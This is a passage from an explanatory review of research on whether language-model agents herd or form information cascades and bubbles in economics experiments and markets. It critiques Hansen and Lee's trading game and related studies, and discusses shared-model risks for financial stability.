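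Llama 3 may have bought on signals of either colour and so ended up in a majority that its own copies had created. Its explanations partly support this. One copy bought on a green signal in the first round, before anybody had traded, and its stated reason was that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100. But another copy's explanation, from a seventh round, did mention the rising price and the earlier purchases.

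### Telling the models when to herd

In the second variation, whenever herding was the best choice, Hansen and Lee added a sentence to the prompt that told the models so and named the trade to make. Under event uncertainty, the models herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was best in 82%. Their mean expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. Hansen and Lee conclude that the models remain reluctant to herd even when told it is the best choice.

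The results for individual models suggest otherwise. Both Claude models and Llama 3 made the same trade whichever signal they received almost exactly as often as herding was classed as the best choice. Nova Pro never made the same trade on both signals, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 47% and 82%. The rest of the gap comes from trades that the other three models made on both signals but that Hansen and Lee class as contrarian or undetermined. When the price was fixed, those three models herded at every opportunity.

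The contrarian and undetermined trades suggest that the hints were faulty. By the paper's formulas, herding is the better choice only once buys or sells lead by two. That takes at least two trades, so at most six of the eight rounds (75%) can qualify. For three of the models, the reported figure is 87.5%, or every round after the first. The program probably recommended herding in some rounds where following the signal was better by the formulas.

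The rise in payoff is also too large. Suppose the first trader buys and the hint leads the other seven to buy regardless of their signals. Only the first purchase carries information, so the asset is worth about 70 on average, while the price climbs from 54 in the second round to 75 in the eighth. The eight traders would gain about 7 lire each on average, but the formulas would give about 25 lire each because they count every copied purchase as a new signal.

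Despite these faults, the results with the hint show that most of the models had no fixed aversion to herding, since they gave up their private signals when the prompt recommended doing so.

### Personas, payoffs and chance

Other variations mattered less. Hansen and Lee gave the models personas, such as a professional trader or a robo-advisor, and in one version gave each copy an age, job and education resembling those of the finance professionals. They also made the lira worthless, or worth a million pounds. Under event uncertainty, signal-following stayed between 94% and 98% in all these versions, and herding never exceeded 0.4%. Changing the temperature or lengthening the sessions did not produce much herding either. Hansen and Lee contrast this stability with Muntoni's (2025) study of how models forecast prices, where the conclusions depended on temperature and instructions.

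The results were less stable when everyone knew that an event had occurred. Average signal-following in that treatment was 61% in the main experiment, about 50% in the three versions with different payoffs, and 90% when the prompt told the models to act like a typical human swayed by greed and fear. Hansen and Lee describe the results for the personas as strikingly similar, but the 90% is an exception. Following the signal is always best in this treatment, so the persona with the least rational description played best. It may have done so by discouraging the faulty calculation of 70 and 30, but Hansen and Lee report that the models' explanations did not reflect their personas.

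Some of this spread is likely to be chance. The version with hints is a rough check, because herding is never best in this treatment and only the first-round prompt differed from the main experiment. That prompt advised following the signal, which models usually do anyway at a price of 50. Yet Claude 3.7's signal-following fell from 71% to 48%, and Claude 3.5's rose from 37% to 52%. Each model had only four sessions, and one early trade can change the prices that all eight copies face for the rest of a session, so differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between versions mean little. The absence of herding under event uncertainty is much better supported, since it recurred in nearly every version.

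### Overlooking the inference or getting it wrong

A model might fail to use the history because it doesn't treat earlier choices as evidence, or because it can't work out what they imply. The first problem calls for a reminder that the choices are evidence, and the second for help with the calculation.

The advisers' cases show that models of this generation can combine several signals. In the medical case, their average confidence in the more likely answer was within four percentage points of the Bayesian value at every strength of evidence. The arithmetic in the fixed-price trading game is no harder. The calculation is harder under event uncertainty, but a model that attempted it and failed would produce a variety of wrong values, whereas the Claude models' explanations nearly always gave 70 and 30.

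This suggests that the Claude models overlooked the inference. Llama 3 may have had the other problem, since its explanations often mentioned earlier trades but its choices never reflected them. Nova Pro fits neither description well, because it traded on one signal and abstained on the other even when told outright to make the same trade with either.

Most of Hansen and Lee's variations can't show whether a model failed to notice the inference or failed to calculate it. The hint supplied the conclusion, so the model didn't have to do either. Raising the payoff could only help a model that was holding back effort, and longer sessions supplied more evidence without drawing attention to it. Reversing the colours tested whether a model could read its own signal.

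Hansen and Lee came closest to giving the models a reminder in the "rational" and "robo-advisor" personas, which told them to use all available information to maximise their payoff. Under event uncertainty, herding was the best choice in 44% to 50% of the decisions made with these personas, but the models herded in less than 0.5%. A general reminder was therefore not enough. Hansen and Lee did not try a specific one, such as pointing out that each earlier trader had also received a signal and leaving the model to draw the conclusion.

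### Whether models recognise the experiment

A language model's training text may include papers that describe these games, their solutions and how people played them. A model that recognised a game might repeat what the papers reported instead of working out an answer.

Hansen and Lee's prompt made Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 experiment easy to recognise. It began by placing the participant in a named economics laboratory at University College London, and it kept other details of the experiment, including the white and blue signals and a currency worth a third of a pound. But the models' choices don't look memorised from that paper. A model following the paper's theory would have herded under event uncertainty, and one copying the professionals' behaviour would have abstained more often and made occasional errors.

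It is harder to rule out that a model recognised the prompt only as an economics experiment. It might then have responded with the expected-value calculation common in texts about such experiments, in which a 70% chance of 100 is worth 70. Running the game without the laboratory, the lire and the coloured signals would test this.

Leng and Yuan's urn experiment closely resembled the textbook version, but GPT-4 didn't reproduce the textbook solution. Its third player often went with its own draw even when the two earlier guesses opposed it. In the advisers' cases, which replace the urns with patients, defendants and start-ups, the models usually followed two matching opinions. Models can therefore use other people's choices without the familiar urn setup. The comparison shows little more than that, because the models and the instructions also changed.

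Hashemi and colleagues used new songs in their markets, but a model could still recognise the design of the Music Lab experiment and might then copy earlier choices because it had read that people do. The agents didn't know about the parallel worlds, so they had fewer clues than a reader of the paper would. Using recipes or household tools instead of songs in the same procedure would remove more of these clues.

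The reversed colours show that wording can matter even when a model doesn't recognise the experiment. The ordinary association of green with gains was enough to make Claude 3.5 get every trade wrong. People are sensitive to wording too, as Schöbel and colleagues found with urns and diagnoses. A change in behaviour after rewording therefore doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original. A better test would keep the wording and add one sentence naming either the correct experiment or a wrong one. If the name alone changed the model's choices, the model would be relying on what it had learned about such experiments in training.

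### Older models, newer models

The trading game and the advisers' cases gave agents private signals, but neither study tested models from after the first half of 2025. The music markets included more recent models, which followed the crowd less than weaker models did. However, agents in those markets had no private signals, so the results can't show whether the newer models would disregard one and follow the crowd.

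Recent papers don't always test recent models. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) repeats the queueing experiment with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) cites the documentation for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tests whether models update their beliefs the way people recruited online do. A model could fail that test by following Bayes' rule more closely than people do.

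Hansen and Lee suggest that better models may be less easily misled by labels, because Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four they tested, handled the reversed colours best. This evidence comes from only one model, which ignored the history as completely as the others did, so getting better at reading a signal need not make a model better at learning from other players.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

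The two private-signal studies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate a cause. A single experiment could vary those differences independently while keeping the evidence the same. Every version would have an asset worth either 0 or 100, a private signal with 70% accuracy, and a history of earlier choices in which one value leads by between zero and four. It would then vary four features:

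- **The question.** Half the prompts would offer the asset at a price of 50, described as fixed by the experimenter and unrelated to its value. The others would simply ask whether it is worth 0 or 100, with a gain of 50 for a right answer and a loss of 50 for a wrong one. The two bets are identical.
- **The others' accuracy.** The prompt would either state that each earlier player saw only their own signal, with 70% accuracy, and followed it, or leave the model to infer this.
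- **The form of the answer.** The model would either list the earlier choices before answering or answer directly.
- **The signal.** The model would either receive one signal or answer for both possible signals, as in the trading game.

These features combine into 16 versions. Each version has nine possible leads (one to four for either value, or none) and two possible signals, which makes 288 situations in total. Presenting each situation in five wordings, and collecting ten answers to each wording, would produce 14,400 answers per model. The cost would be manageable, since Hashemi and colleagues used 12,960 agents per model, each of which answered two prompts. The models should include Claude 3.7 and current models with and without reasoning.

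The most informative cases are those in which the signal contradicts a lead of two or more. If models followed the majority in these cases only when the prompt stated the others' accuracy, they would be failing to infer that accuracy in the trading game. If they followed the majority less often whenever a price appeared, even one they knew to be arbitrary, the price would be causing them to calculate from a single signal. If listing the earlier choices were enough to change their answers, they would have been overlooking evidence they could use. The features might also matter only in combination, which is the reason to test all 16 versions instead of changing one feature at a time.

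If a model still ignored the history, the researchers could add help in stages. They could first remind it that earlier players had their own signals. Next, they could give it the probability implied by the history, so that it only had to combine that probability with its own signal. Finally, they could tell it the best choice, as Hansen and Lee did. The first stage at which the model changed its answer would show which step it had been missing.

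If none of the four features mattered, the results might differ because of the trading story or the memory of earlier explanations that Hansen and Lee gave each copy of the model. Replacing the traders with doctors would test the effect of the story, and removing the explanations would test the effect of the memory.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* reports that measurements of one agent can predict how far posts spread through a population, if the measurements record what the agent responds to, including the number of contacts it sees. Researchers could similarly use the 14,400 answers to single prompts to predict how often a chain of eight copies would end in a wrong cascade, then run the chain to check. They could also have one model make the choices and another read them to find out whether a failure to learn came from the senders or the readers.

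## Whether the laboratory findings carry over to markets

In Hansen and Lee's trading game, a computer drew a separate signal for each trader. Real traders often read the same news, and many may come to rely on the same few language models. Those traders could then buy and sell together even if none of them herded. So evidence that models don't herd is not enough to show that they would make markets calmer.

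### Three ways to end up making the same trade

Suppose ten funds each trade once in an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each has a signal that is 70% accurate. If the signals are independent and every fund follows its own, all ten make the same trade only about 3% of the time.

Imitation makes agreement more common. If the price stays at 50 and the first two funds buy, all the others should buy too, whatever their signals, and those with bad signals are then herding.

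Shared information can produce even more agreement without any copying. If all ten funds get their signal from one news service, they always make the same trade, even if none of them knows what the others are doing, and 30% of the time they are all wrong. Hansen and Lee mention that economists call this "spurious herding". It can also distort the price, because a market maker who mistakes ten buys for ten independent signals raises the price to 99.98, although the one signal behind them justifies only 70.

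Funds that make the same error can make the same trade even when their signals are independent. If all ten funds use a model that values the asset from its signal alone, as the Claude models usually did in the trading game, they all sell at 84.48, including the funds with good signals. This isn't herding either, because the funds are selling after earlier trades, mostly buys, raised the price.

Funds that use language models may make the same trades because they copy one another, read the same news, or use the same model. An experimenter can separate these causes by hiding the other funds' trades, giving each fund its own source of news, or having the funds use different models. In a real market, all three causes may operate at once.

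### A market in which everyone knows the value

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models in a type of market where people reliably produce bubbles. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After the last round, the experimenters bought back every share for 14.

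A share paid 0.7 per round on average, the same as the interest on 14 units of cash, so it was worth 14 throughout. Traders submitted orders to buy and sell at chosen prices, and the market price was the one at which the most shares would change hands.

Most markets contained 20 copies of one model. Three others mixed six models, with four copies of each. For comparison, the researchers ran 19 markets with people. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the price and 14) and its square root, which is easier to interpret.

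| Traders | Mean squared error | Square root | What the price did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 | Stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 | Stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
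| Six models mixed | 5.86 | 2.4 | Near 14 in two markets, a bubble in the third |
| People (average price) | 429.80 | 20.7 | Bubble and crash |

Even GPT-3.5 kept the price about four times closer to 14 than people did. The human figure uses the average price across all the human markets, which cancels out some of the deviations, so individual human markets were typically even further from 14.

However, the prompt helped the models by giving the buyback price and warning that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might lose money. People received equivalent instructions, but a model had the text in its prompt every time it placed an order, which may have made the shares' value harder to overlook.

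Hansen and Lee cite this result to support their view that AI could make bubbles less likely. Henning and colleagues instead emphasise that language models are poor substitutes for people in market experiments. They also found that the models' final portfolios were more alike than people's, which suggests that the models' strategies varied less.

This market tests whether traders will pay more than an asset is worth, but not how they weigh a private signal against the history, because nobody has a private signal. Everyone knows the dividends, the interest rate and the buyback price, so earlier trades add no information about what a share is worth. A model that ignored those trades would price the share at 14 and look perfectly rational, whereas ignoring the history was the main mistake in Hansen and Lee's game.

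Past prices are still useful for predicting what other traders will pay. Someone might buy a share at 20 hoping to sell it at 25, and if enough traders do this, a bubble forms. But these traders aren't herding in the sense used for the urn and trading games, because they have no contrary signal to ignore.

### When forecasts set the price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much larger bubbles in some markets of language models. They repeated a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues in which six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The participants never traded. A formula turned their forecasts into the price:

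price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so high forecasts nearly come true. Participants earned more the closer their forecasts were to the price, and nothing if they missed by more than 7. They knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000, though participants learned this only if they tried to go higher.

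Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in 6 to 20 markets with six copies of that model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price (value 60) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 |
| People (2008) | 83% | 204 |
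| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 |
| o3 | 100% | 145 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma and four others | 0% | 58 to 76 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 to 61 |

OLMO-Think's price peaked at about 954 on average, close to the maximum that the limit on forecasts allows. Most of the models that formed no bubbles still made systematically biased forecasts. Only the three models in the last row stayed at or very near the true value.

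Reasoning didn't always prevent bubbles. Qwen3-14B formed them when it reasoned before answering but not when the researchers turned its reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate an accelerating trend but don't settle on the asset's value.

Some of the three accurate models' accuracy may come from having read about the experiment in training, since each could identify the original study or its main result when asked about the instructions. However, o3 also recognised the experiment and still formed a bubble every time. None of the models could report how high the original bubbles had risen.

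Saxena and colleagues also combined six different models in a further 50 markets. Only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but about half of the mixed markets had a bubble. In 12% of the markets, the price was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and became volatile later.

The two accurate models stopped forecasting 60, so they didn't hold the price down. If both had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 657, but it went well beyond that. Joining the trend made sense because they earned money for predicting the price, even when it was far above the asset's value.

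The effect of adding one agent that used a different model depended on its strategy. In markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a single Gemini-3-Flash agent tried to predict the others' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles formed and burst faster than in markets with six Qwen agents. A single GPT-5 Mini agent was more cautious. It earned only 320 points, but bubbles took longer to build and deflate.

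The agents' forecast errors have a part they share and a part that differs between them. If the price is 100 and all six agents forecast 110, the whole error is shared. If three forecast 90 and three forecast 110, none of the error is shared, because the average forecast is correct. In the mixed markets, 41% of the mean squared error was shared, so using different models did not make the errors independent. However, all six agents were extrapolating from the same prices, so the shared part may come from common information as much as from similar models.

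Saxena and colleagues argue that earlier studies found stable markets because they tested too narrow a range of models. That may be part of the explanation, since no model appears in both their study and the one by Henning and colleagues, but the tasks also differ. Henning's traders had limited cash, and anyone who paid 40 for a share and couldn't resell it received only the buyback price of 14. Saxena's forecasters had no money at risk in the asset and no buyback price to anchor them. But the design of Henning's market can't be the whole reason for its stability, because people produced large bubbles in it. Testing the same models in both markets would show how much the task matters.

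### Cascades among agents trading real money

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day period in which language-model agents traded cryptocurrency tokens with their users' money. The authors belong to the company that ran the market, so the operator is reporting on its own system. Each agent managed a separate account, called a vault, and all the agents used the same model.

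On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults, or 45%, bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents couldn't communicate with each other, but they saw the same market data, and each purchase increased the trading volume and price momentum that later agents saw. In the largest wave of selling, 438 sales of another token came a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", defined as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. Ten vaults are only 0.3% of those active on the third day, so some of these cascades could easily be coincidences. The FEET purchases are much harder to explain by chance. But neither count measures information cascades as the urn experiments do, because nobody knows what each agent would have done without seeing the others' trades.

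The authors say they cannot isolate a single cause. The pattern fits markets in which traders rush to buy whatever is attracting attention, but the authors think that similar prompts, the shared model and the common market data probably amplified it. They describe the evidence on herding as observational because they didn't vary any of these factors during the event.

Researchers could test for imitation by giving the agents their FEET prompts again, but with the volume and momentum figures from before the rush. Agents that bought only when they saw the later figures would be responding to other agents' trades. If they bought either way, the shared model, prompts or other information would better explain the purchases. Repeating the test with a different model would help separate the model's influence from that of the prompts.

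### Simulated markets with independent mistakes

In their March 2026 draft, Hansen and Lee simulated longer markets to see whether prices would approach the asset's true value. They ran each simulation 1,000 times, with 100 rounds per run. In the first simulations, which included event uncertainty, they assumed that all traders behaved the same way.

The average pricing error quickly fell towards zero when all traders followed their signals, but not when all of them herded or all of them traded against the majority. Traders who always made the most profitable choice brought the price close to the true value faster in a typical run. In a minority of runs, however, misleading early signals led them to move the price to the wrong value, which kept the average error above zero.

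The simulations probably exaggerate the damage from herding. Because the price formula counts a herd's purchases as new evidence, a wrong herd can push the price almost all the way to the wrong value.

Hansen and Lee then used the mix of decisions from the laboratory. The table shows how far the price was from the true value after 100 rounds of event uncertainty, on a scale where the largest possible error is 100.

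| Simulated traders | Median error | Upper quartile | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.19 | 0.51 | 4.57 |
| Finance professionals | 0.37 | 0.82 | 78.24 |
| Half models, half professionals | 0.19 | 0.59 | 34.53 |
| Models told when to herd | 0.04 | 0.13 | 99.99 |

Both the models and the professionals usually ended very close to the right price, but the models got there faster. After 100 rounds, the two groups differed most clearly in their worst runs. Even that difference nearly disappeared when everyone knew that an event had occurred, with a largest error of 99.38 for the models and 99.89 for the professionals.

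These results depend on the assumption that each trader's decision is drawn separately, so one trader's mistake doesn't make another trader more likely to make the same one. This assumption matters for the debate about shared models because independent mistakes largely cancel out over enough trades, while shared mistakes don't.

For example, suppose that all traders follow their signals, which are 70% accurate. If the signals are independent, about 70 of 100 trades go in the right direction and the price approaches the true value. Suppose instead that 30% of the traders get their signal from the same AI system, and this signal is wrong. The other 70% have independent signals, but only 70% of those are right, so about 49% of all trades go in the right direction. The price drifts towards the wrong value, even though no trader has copied another.

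This would happen whenever the shared signal was wrong, which is 30% of the time. If all the traders shared one signal, the average error after 100 rounds would be about 30, compared with well under 1 when the signals are independent. Real markets have some protection against this, because traders who notice that the price has gone too far can bet against it. Neither the example nor Hansen and Lee's simulations include such traders.

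Traders who misinterpret their signals in the same way can also mislead a market, even if all the signals are independent. When Hansen and Lee reversed the signal colours, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision. If more than half the traders used a model with that fault, most trades would go in the wrong direction and the price would again approach the wrong value.

### The same model at many firms

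Financial authorities have raised concerns about AI trading. Hansen and Lee report that the International Monetary Fund lists increased herding among the most cited risks of generative AI. They also cite the Financial Stability Board on "model monoculture", in which many firms depend on the same models, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee on market concentration.

The best evidence that models would calm markets comes from Henning and colleagues' experiment, where models kept prices close to 14 and people produced large bubbles. Hansen and Lee's laboratory results support the narrower claim that models seldom follow a crowd against their own signals. The newer models that kept the price at or near 60 in Saxena and colleagues' experiment also fit the view that models would calm markets, but they kept it there only in markets without other kinds of model.

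The best evidence for the authorities' concern comes from experiments in which copies of one model failed together. All the copies of Claude 3.5 misread the reversed colours, and copies of o3-mini produced a bubble in every market. The rush to buy FEET shows that more than 1,500 agents using one model can also trade in the same direction with real money, but it doesn't show that the shared model caused them to.

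Using several models does not always prevent bubbles. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash priced the asset perfectly, while markets that combined it with five other models had bubbles about half the time. A market that depends on one model may be very stable or consistently unstable, and a regulator may not know which until conditions change. For example, Claude 3.5's colour problem did not appear when green meant good news.

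Hansen and Lee suggest that regulators may need stress tests designed for AI. Regulators could test for shared errors by giving many firms' trading systems separate evidence about the same asset, hiding the other firms' trades from each system, and counting how often the systems made the same mistake. Repeating the test with one misleading news report sent to every firm would show how much common information added to the number of shared mistakes.
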